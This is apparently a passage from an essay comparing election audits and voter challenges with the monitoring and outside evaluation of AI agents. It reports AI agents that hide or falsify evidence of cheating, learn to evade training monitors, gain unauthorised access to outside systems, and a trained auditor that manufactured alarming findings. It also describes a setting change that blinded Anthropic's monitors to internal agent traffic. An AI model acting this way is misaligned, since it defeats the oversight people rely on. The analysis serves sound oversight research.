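In the last row, auditing every session would not help either. Hiding usually has some drawback for the agent, such as extra steps that lower its chance of finishing the task. If the agent loses 4 points by erasing the evidence, it still ends up 6 points ahead. Erasing stops being worthwhile only when that loss exceeds the gain.

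The agent must also be unable to find out beforehand whether an audit is coming. Suppose it can give up 2 points to find out, and then misbehaves only when no audit is coming. With 1% audits, it earns 0.99 × 10 − 2 = 7.9 points on average, however large the penalty, because it never incurs the penalty. It would gain from this strategy until the audit rate reached 80%. Gans and Holden point out that rare, severe audits are the most vulnerable to it.

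False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an agent that risks punishment for honest work has less to lose by misbehaving. Suppose an agent gains 10 points by misbehaving, 10% of sessions are audited, and the penalty is 200 points. If audits catch all misbehavior, a guilty agent loses 20 points on average. If they also wrongly condemn 60% of the honest sessions they examine, an honest agent loses 12 points on average. Misbehaving then adds only 8 points to the expected penalty, less than the 10 points gained.

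### Why stronger auditing can catch fewer violators

Gans and Holden's most awkward result for developers is that more auditing can lower the chance of catching the agents it fails to deter, because it gives them more reason to hide. In the next example, the gain is again 10 points but the penalty is only 20. An agent that hides loses 3 points, and the evidence still has a 20% chance of surviving.

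| Chance of audit | Average result if open | Average result if hidden | Agent's best choice | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 6.6 | Violate openly | 10% |
| 30% | 4 | 5.8 | Violate and hide | 6% |
| 50% | 0 | 5 | Violate and hide | 10% |
| 100% | −10 | 3 | Violate and hide | 20% |

Raising the audit rate from 10% to 30% reduces the chance of catching the agent from 10% to 6%. A developer who looked only at the number of violations found would think the agent had improved. Because some evidence survives, the developer could still deter the agent at the 30% rate by raising the penalty from 20 to about 117. Hiding evidence can also do harm, for example if the agent falsifies a log that other people rely on.

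Legal scholars had noticed the same tension in human law enforcement. Sanchirico (2006) argued in *Detection Avoidance* that punishing people for destroying evidence encourages them to hide less, but also to hide more carefully whatever they still hide. He recommended designing investigations so that people gain less from hiding evidence. Russian election officials who swapped ballots had little need to disguise it elaborately, since by most accounts they expected no punishment even if caught.

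An agent can come to hide its cheating without planning to. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) treats training as a form of natural selection, in which penalising the cheating that a monitor detects leaves undetected cheating to spread. In its mathematical model, a penalty can restore honest effort on tasks the system is confident it can solve. On other tasks, the penalty replaces open cheating with hidden cheating whenever hiding is a smaller disadvantage than the penalty it avoids and hidden cheating is more rewarding than honest work. If the task is impossible and both cheating and hiding are easy, only near-certain detection prevents the switch to hidden cheating.

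Impossible tasks are dangerous because agents get no reward for being honest on them. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points, an agent can get one only by cheating, and the developer detects 60% of cheating but responds only by withholding the points. Cheating then earns 4 points on average, and giving up earns zero. Both papers recommend giving credit for stopping. If an agent gets 5 points for truthfully reporting that it can't solve the task, it does better to stop. The drawback is that an agent with a 40% chance of solving a hard task honestly would also do better to give up.

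Gans and Holden also propose making evidence harder to erase, reducing what the agent gains from a violation, and making hiding harder or removing some ways of doing it. In the Hugging Face incident, they argue, the evidence survived the agents' attempts to alter it, but the agents expected to lose at most their credit for the task. Hochberg also suggests that developers withdraw the reward for cheating, and that they test whether a penalty has worked by comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one. If the share of sessions flagged by the training monitor falls from 10% to 1%, while the share flagged by the independent monitor falls only from 10% to 8%, the agent has probably learned to avoid the training monitor's flags.

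These results mostly come from theoretical models, which real agents may not fit. Gans and Holden assume that the agent understands the audit rules and responds to them sensibly. They concede that a formal penalty may not change how an agent ranks its actions, and that an agent may give up nothing to hide if it uses the developer's resources. Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs. Scoring the outputs again with fixed internal representations revealed some problems that probes on the trained models had missed, but finding other failures required checking behaviour.

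### Mass challenges to voter registrations

An outsider who wants to set off an alarm about American voters can often do so legally. Most states let citizens challenge another person's right to vote. Challengers used to rely on personal knowledge, such as knowing that a relative on the rolls had died. Georgia's 2021 election law explicitly allowed each citizen to challenge an unlimited number of people in the same county, and a few activists began using spreadsheets to file challenges.

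ProPublica collected records from 30 Georgia counties, including the 20 most populous, and found that six right-wing activists had filed about 89,000 of 100,000 challenges. Election boards upheld roughly 11,100. At least 2,350 voters lost their registration, and at least 8,700 received "challenged" status, which can force a person to cast a provisional ballot that officials decide on later.

Reviews elsewhere suggest that most mass challenges fail. Walker (2024) reported in *Efforts to challenge Pennsylvania voters’ mail ballot applications fizzle* that challengers had withdrawn, or officials had dismissed, all of the more than 4,000 challenges filed in Pennsylvania over two weeks. Protect Democracy's *Analyzing mass voter challenges in 2024* examined about 35,000 challenges in six states. Only 34 concerned citizenship, while 98.6% alleged that the voter had moved. More than half of the voters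 were already on inactive status because officials suspected they had moved, and 435 had left the rolls before the challenge.

| Place and period | Challenges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30 Georgia counties, from 2021 | about 100,000 | about 11% upheld |
| Pennsylvania, two weeks in 2024 | more than 4,000 | none upheld |
| Six states, 2024 | about 35,000 | about 15% of voters later removed |

Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that opposes mass challenges, could not tell whether the removals in the last row resulted from the challenges or from routine maintenance.

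A board's decision to uphold a challenge is also poor evidence that the challenge was right. Gwinnett County received the most challenges of the 30 counties and dismissed almost all of them. Fulton County made about 1,700 of the 2,350 removals, mostly before it hired a more experienced lawyer and changed its approach. In Forsyth County, the board removed Joseph Riggs, a homeless man who had registered at a post office box. Homeless people in Georgia can register at the place nearest to where they sleep, but nobody told Riggs, and he did not vote in 2022. The board's vice chair, who had argued for the removal, later called it "a mistake".

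Challengers say they are helping. Jason Frazier, who filed almost 10,000 challenges in Fulton County, described himself as "free labor" for the system. About 4,000 of his challenges claimed that an address was invalid, and most of those addresses just had the wrong compass direction after the street name, such as "SE" for "NE". When somebody challenged Frazier for registering at a business address, he called the challenge frivolous and retaliatory. Of the roughly 800 people on his lists who had recently voted in a primary in the county, 78% had voted in the Democratic primary, compared with 67% of voters countywide. The difference could reflect partisan targeting or only the kinds of address he was looking for. ProPublica also found that some challenges identified real errors, though officials would have corrected many of them anyway, sometimes more slowly.

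Whatever the motive, a mistaken challenge places little burden on the challenger and a considerable one on other people. Officials described extra hearings, thousands of letters, and bills for lawyers and technology consultants. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, notifying 2,472 challenged voters in Cobb County would cost about $1,600, or 65 cents each, not counting staff time. Chris Ramsey, a cancer patient with a weakened immune system, travelled to a crowded hearing in Atlanta because of a clerical error in his address.

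Cobb County has since started charging challengers for the letters, The Columbian reported. The charge is small for someone with a single well-founded challenge but adds up for someone who files thousands. In Becker's terms, it raises the cost of a false alarm above zero, though $1,600 would not stop a well-funded organisation.

These challenges continued after the 2026 midterms. A Republican member of the Forsyth County election board used a data tool to challenge dozens of ballots, four of them on the grounds that the voters were dead. Clark, Blau and Harris (2026) report in *A Tool Built by Election Deniers Said These Voters Were Dead* that all four were alive. The board rejected the challenges, according to *Forsyth County Election Board Rejects 'Dead Voter' Challenges* (Focal News, 2026).

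### False alarms that discredit the monitor

Researchers have shown that outsiders can also make AI safety filters flag harmless use. The damage depends on how many flags people can review. Suppose reviewers can read 100 flags a day and a monitor normally raises 100, five of them real. If someone provokes another 900 false flags a day, reviewers who choose at random will read one in ten and find a real case about every two days instead of five a day. A guilty agent's chance of being checked by a human falls to a tenth of what it was, so the penalty would need to be ten times as large to deter it equally.

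Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, reach a similar conclusion about regulators that use AI to watch companies. When people with limited time must review the flagged violations, the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection. Spending a little more on AI monitoring may simply create a backlog.

A publicised false alarm can do more damage than a backlog. A story about a living voter on a list of the dead spreads more easily than an error rate, and anyone who wants to get rid of the monitor can use the story to argue that every flag is worthless. Discrediting the monitor would benefit a user whose misconduct it keeps catching, or a manager who wants to stop paying for it.

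People who provoke false alarms in elections more often want to discredit the result than to discredit the officials' checks. A dismissed challenge can still help them do that, because a person who hears that activists questioned 30,000 registrations may never hear that the board rejected nearly all of the challenges. Protect Democracy says that groups seeking to undermine public confidence back the challenges. The lopsided filing figures are consistent with that claim, but they don't show what any particular challenger intended.

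Because outsiders can provoke false alarms, a company that runs a monitor could blame every embarrassing flag on saboteurs. But ordinary monitors also raise plenty of false alarms without sabotage. Fulton County, for example, raised false alarms about its own voters without any involvement from activists. In October 2026, the ACLU of Georgia (2026) found that the county had marked 7,642 voters as challenged, more than 7,000 of them because it had classed their addresses as nonresidential. In a random selection of 1,100 addresses, hundreds were houses, apartments or mixed-use buildings. The county replied that the classifications would not affect anyone's eligibility.

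### Training an auditor that finds too much

The way developers reward a monitor can lead it to inflate its findings. Rosu and Wang showed this in an experiment that Anthropic published in October 2026. They trained a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to audit other models by questioning them in invented scenarios and reporting any hidden misbehaviour.

They first tried two simple rewards, each scoring one investigation at a time. One was a score for how concerning the auditor's findings were. The other was an all-or-nothing reward for investigating models whose instructions contained a planted hidden behaviour. Both failed because the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. In an analysis of 81,000 transcripts, the auditor trained on the concern score pressed its targets for confessions, while the one trained on the all-or-nothing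 reward became aggressive and manipulative.

The concern score fails because it rewards alarm whether or not the alarm is justified. An auditor who pressures a harmless model into saying something sinister scores high, while an honest auditor of the same model has nothing to report and scores low.

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario and reward the better one. This was harder to game, because an auditor could no longer earn points merely by sounding alarmed if the rival investigation had better evidence. But comparison alone was not enough, because if every model in training has a planted behaviour, an auditor that always assumes there is one will always be right. They therefore devoted half of the training to avoiding false accusations, using models with no planted behaviour, and found that these models were necessary to keep false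 positives low.

| Score | Trained Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism of the scenarios | 14.0 (4.6 before training) | 13.1 |

The trained auditor also scored 99.6 on a measure of avoiding false positives. On the combined score, this small model matched the much larger Opus 4.6. The auditor's best version had stopped pushing for confessions and instead ran controlled experiments, changing one scenario after another to see how the target responded. It also did well on a separate set of models whose hidden behaviour came from further training rather than written instructions. Auditors remain harder to reward properly in real audits, because there is no planted behaviour to check their findings against.

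### What observers, officials and companies stand to lose

People who run monitors also respond to incentives, and they tend to count only their own losses when deciding whether to raise an alarm. A company that would lose far more from a false alarm than from silence about a real problem might wait until it is 90% sure, even if the public would want to hear about any problem with more than a 10% chance of being real. The company would then keep quiet, without lying, about every case between 10% and 90%.

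Election observers often face the opposite pressure. A mission that approves a stolen election can lose its reputation, whereas the OAS kept its role after its disputed claims about Bolivia and never withdrew them. An established observer therefore risks relatively little by raising an alarm. A "zombie" monitor, by contrast, exists to approve elections, so it has a strong incentive to report too little. The label "observer" is thus a poor guide to which way a group will err, and who invites and pays the group may be a better one.

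Election officials can have an incentive to play down fraud or to exaggerate it. Fraud looks like a failure by whoever ran the election. But a politician who campaigns against illegal voting gains from a large number of cases, which helps explain why some officials announced lists of suspected noncitizens before anybody had checked them. *Georgia election board promotes new voter-roll tool ahead of midterms* (Groves, 2026) reported in July 2026 that staff of Georgia's State Election Board were promoting ELLY, a voter-roll program made by a retired doctor. In tests, ELLY wrongly flagged one voter as dead, another as voting twice and others as living at nonresidential addresses. An investigator for the board had already sent one county spreadsheets of suspect voters.

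AI companies are usually tempted to report too little, but they can also choose whom to blame. Ranjit Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to stories about agents "going rogue" because such stories obscure the company's responsibility for the conditions that made a breach possible. A company may therefore be willing to publish an alarming account of an agent's behaviour if it distracts from the company's own decisions. An audit firm whose clients pay for striking results has a different temptation, similar to that of the auditor Rosu and Wang rewarded for concern.

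*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a protocol for auditing AI agents. The protocol would record who pays each auditor and who can give it instructions. It would also require auditors to publish their detection rate and false-positive rate together or not at all, because either rate is easy to make perfect if the other is ignored.

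## Audits and outside evaluators that can settle an alarm

Knowing who pays an auditor helps readers decide how far to trust a finding, but it doesn't show whether the finding is right. An alarm does less damage when both sides can check it against evidence that neither controls. In elections with paper ballots, officials can check the result by examining a random sample of the ballots. AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders examine their agents and monitors, but those outsiders work with records that are easier to alter and harder to interpret than paper ballots.

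### How a risk-limiting audit works

A risk-limiting audit checks a reported winner against the paper ballots. In the simplest version, called ballot polling, officials draw ballots at random and read them by eye until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the reported result. The risk limit is the largest possible chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner. With a 5% limit, officials would correct a wrong outcome at least 95% of the time.

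Officials use a running score to decide when to stop checking ballots. Suppose there are two candidates and the reported margin is a fraction m of the votes. The score starts at 1. Officials multiply it by 1 + m for each ballot for the reported winner and by 1 − m for each ballot for the loser. They stop when the score reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a 5% limit.

If the election was really a tie, the average multiplier is ½(1 + m) + ½(1 − m) = 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. Such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance is even smaller if the reported winner actually lost. If the reported margin is correct, the logarithm of the score grows by about m²/2 per ballot on average, which gives

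ballots needed ≈ 2 ln(1 ÷ risk limit) ÷ m²

For a 5% limit, the top of the fraction is about 6, so a 10% margin requires about 600 ballots (6 ÷ 0.01) and a 1% margin requires about 60,000 (6 ÷ 0.0001). With a 10% margin, 600 ballots that split 330 to 270 bring the score to 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰, or about 20. These are typical numbers, and an unlucky sample can require more ballots. The size of the electorate hardly matters unless the sample would include a large share of the ballots.

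Some voting systems also record how the machine read each ballot. Officials can then compare each ballot they draw with its record, which makes the audit much more efficient. The figures in the last column of the table assume that they find no discrepancies.

| Margin | Ballot polling | Ballot comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 60 |
| 5% | 2,400 | 120 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 620 |
| 0.25% | 960,000 | 2,500 |

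This kind of audit lets officials establish who won without first explaining an anomaly. In the 2026 race for governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa led Greg Abbott by about 7.3% of their combined vote, so a ballot-polling audit would need a sample of about 1,100 ballots. If the sample confirmed Hinojosa's lead, officials wouldn't need to know why turnout had risen by 1.8 million, or why Republican shares across the country were close to 85% of Trump's, to establish that she had won. The audit would also test Trump's accusation against "the machines", because a faulty or hacked counting machine can't change what voters have already marked on paper.

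A risk-limiting audit is reliable only if the ballots are genuine and complete. In Vlasikha, where people apparently swapped ballots overnight, a random sample of the substituted ballots would have confirmed the false result. Officials therefore need to store ballots securely and check that the number of ballots matches the number of people who voted. The audit also can't show whether those people were eligible.

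### Where officials use these audits, and whether voters believe them

Colorado held the first statewide risk-limiting audits in 2017, and several other states, including Rhode Island and Georgia, have since adopted them. Georgia audited its 2020 presidential race, in which Joe Biden led by about a quarter of a percentage point. A ballot-polling audit would have required sampling around a million ballots, so officials counted all five million by hand. They found several thousand ballots that counties had left out of the original count, but Biden still won.

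Many states instead check a fixed share of precincts or machines. This can expose a faulty machine, but it doesn't limit the chance of confirming a wrong winner, because the sample doesn't grow when the race is close. Crosscheck reports that every certified audit of the 2026 midterms confirmed accurate results. That is strong evidence against widespread counting errors, but its strength for any one race depends on the kind of audit and the margin.

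An audit can convince a statistician and still fail to reassure voters. In *Trust in the Count* (2024), Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues describe survey experiments with 2,000 Americans in which the way officials conducted an audit, especially who ran it and how they announced the results, affected trust more than what they found. This fits the finding by Carey, Fogarty and colleagues that reassurance works better when it comes from an especially credible source.

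People who voted for the loser are harder to persuade. Georgia finished its hand count in November 2020, but the dispute continued. Several weeks later, Texas went to court with Charles Cicchetti's claim that the difference between Georgia's early and late ballots was suspicious, even though people had already read both sets by hand.

An open audit gives doubters less to object to. In Colorado, officials roll ten-sided dice in public to produce the number that starts the random selection of ballots. Anyone can put that number into the published procedure and see which ballots should be drawn, so a sceptic doesn't have to trust officials to choose fairly.

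### What outside evaluators may see and publish

The closest equivalent at an AI company is an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works there with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) traces the practice to March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitors. The evaluator found that changing one setting made the system misclassify traffic from Anthropic's internal agents, which greatly reduced the chance that a monitor would read it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, so someone testing the model from outside the company would have had little chance of finding it.

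METR and Redwood Research had less access when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. Being on site still helped, because they could ask how OpenAI had assembled its datasets and request a fuller set of transcripts.

Both companies announced longer arrangements in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so Anthropic will show it to evaluators instead of publishing it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced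 agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In Apollo Research's part, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods used to align and control them or their successors.

The table compares these arrangements with a more limited review that METR published in October.

| Arrangement | Access | Company's power over publication |
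|---|---|---|
| METR's October review for Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto, but can redact certain categories |
| OpenAI's four assessors | A scope agreed with each | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Under the two newer arrangements, evaluators can publish findings the company dislikes. But EconoTimes reports that Anthropic itself decides whether a passage falls into a category it may redact. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay could also matter, since a warning about an agent already in use becomes less useful every week. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what Apollo could not examine.

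Even without a veto, a company can remove much of the evidence from an outside evaluator's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe, at least in general terms, every redaction that was important to those conclusions.

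Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't judge it for themselves. This is a serious loss because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued that outsiders should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra expected some redactions, but the November assessment still fell well short of the openness the essay called for.

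Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, doubts in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can check Anthropic at all, arguing that it has too few staff, has authority only as long as Anthropic allows, and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

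Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Those conditions don't cover friendships or the evaluators' authority. Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners is weakest on authority, because examiners have legal powers and a bank can't make them leave. Charnock and colleagues also point out that some senior American examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised.

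The officials who audit an election often work for the office that ran it, so they are not independent of it either. But observers can watch them handle the ballots, and anyone can repeat the random selection. METR's readers can't repeat its work, so they have more reason to care whether METR is independent.

### Reviewing a risk report without seeing the evidence

The October review shows how much evaluators can learn from a company's own account. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment of misalignment in high-stakes settings on eight claims. One is that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the company had raised its estimate of overall misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

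Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the risk report. They could judge whether the company's claims supported its conclusion, but they could not inspect the systems behind those claims or look for evidence that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic could have blocked the review but did not. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Still, if a company can block reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than the full set it commissioned.

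Checking an argument is worthwhile even when the reviewer ends up accepting its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report. Anthropic had used a staff survey as evidence that its model could not automate research, and METR found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. It wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence showed that the model could not do this work.

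METR had much more access when it examined the same subject in the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR based its judgement on extensive internal data but still did not reach a definite answer.

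### Apollo's claims about monitoring

An evaluator with good access still has to decide what to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) gives six such claims about whether a company would notice an agent evading its monitors and disclose the incident properly.

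The first claim is that monitors run everywhere the company uses agents internally. An evaluator could test this by comparing a list of all agent activity, taken from computing records, with the sessions the monitors read. The list must come from outside the monitoring system, which has no record of the sessions it misses. OpenAI's monitors were not running where its agents attacked Hugging Face, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions a gap in one of Anthropic's safety classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months.

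The second claim is that the monitors are capable of detecting a model that begins running inside the company without authorisation or oversight. Evaluators could test this by staging such events without warning the people who review flags. They would need to stage many events of different kinds. By the rule of three, a monitor that catches all of 60 staged events could still miss up to 5% of similar ones.

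The third claim is that the monitors can be trusted. monika_j and Hobbhahn point out that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may share the faults of the agent it watches. An evaluator could show the monitor identical misconduct, attributed sometimes to a copy of itself and sometimes to an unrelated model. If it reported 90% of the misconduct attributed to the unrelated model but only 60% of that attributed to its copy, it would be judging the copy more leniently and possibly protecting it.

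To check a company's disclosures, evaluators would need its full list of confirmed incidents, including those it decided not to publish. They should also ask for the false-positive rate and find out how many flags people read.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) adds four broader claims, including that models never attempted to subvert their developers during internal deployment. One clear counterexample would refute that claim, but finding none can't prove it, and neither can OpenAI's count of zero top-level alerts.

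Cotra doubts that verification should come first, because companies' current claims are too general to be cleanly proved or disproved, and would rather have investigators develop their own hypotheses and look for new evidence. The two approaches are compatible if developers make their claims precise. The claim that monitors would detect a rogue agent is too vague to test, but an evaluator could test a claim that they catch 90% of specified kinds of staged misconduct within an hour while flagging no more than 1 in 10,000 harmless sessions.

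### Why a session log is not a ballot

A ballot is a fixed record made by a voter, and election law defines what its marks mean. An AI agent, by contrast, produces much of its own session log, including the reasoning that monitors read. Agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of some transcripts. Even unaltered logs may become less informative as models change. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

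People also disagree about what logs show, as they did about the session in which a model was repeatedly asked for the time. Ballots can be ambiguous too, but auditors can allow for the worst case. Suppose a candidate leads by 10 percentage points and 1% of the ballots are disputed. If all the disputed ballots had been counted for the winner, giving them to the loser would cut the lead to 8 points, and the audit would need about 940 ballots instead of 600.

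Disputed sessions weaken an audit more when misconduct is rare. Suppose a company claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions involve severe misconduct. If reviewers read 30,000 randomly chosen sessions and found none, the rule of three would support the claim. But if they could not agree about 1 session in 1,000, the sample would contain about 30 disputed cases. Counting them all as misconduct would give a rate ten times the company's limit, while counting none would support the claim. A larger sample would not help, because the number of disputed cases would grow in proportion.

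Random sampling is still useful for detecting common kinds of misconduct, and OpenAI already forwards a random sample of sessions that its first layer did not flag. An outside evaluator could make the selection more credible by choosing the sessions after the company has finalized the full list. But a sample can easily miss a single catastrophic session among millions, whereas an election audit doesn't have to find every altered ballot, because a few rarely change who won.

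Preserved logs let investigators go back and look for something they missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The prospect of outside review then helped expose a fourth incident, from January, before METR had read the logs. In August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR found the incident in a set that the first search had missed.

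Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million (about 2%), which a Claude model reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but proves little about how well the search detects incidents, because a search with only a 50% chance of finding each one would find all four about one time in 16. The incidents were also similar, since all four came from tests built by the same outside partner.

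Old logs are useful only if nobody has changed or deleted them. A company could store them on a system that its agents can't write to, and immediately give an evaluator a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code that won't match if anyone alters the file. These steps would prevent a repeat of Vlasikha, where the authorities destroyed the video that could have settled the question. They would not reveal whether an agent's written reasoning was honest.

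The remaining safeguard is to decide in advance what will happen after a bad finding. If the sample in a risk-limiting audit is going badly for the reported winner, election officials can't stop the audit; they have to keep drawing ballots or count them all. Charnock and colleagues recommend something similar for AI companies, with terms agreed before the assessment begins, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a senior employee who is accountable for the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. However, they mention that an exit clause could let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish, which would allow it to end an assessment that was going badly.

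A rule fixed in advance also needs a threshold that people can recognise. METR was uncertain whether Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold. It is easier to agree on whether an agent switched off a monitor than on how much AI has accelerated a company's research, so a rule that requires a pause when an agent switches off a monitor leaves less room for argument. Companies can also change their thresholds, and the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* list a change to its threshold for automated research since the previous report. There may be good reasons to revise a threshold as models improve, but a company that can rewrite its own rule is less constrained by it than an election office is by state law.
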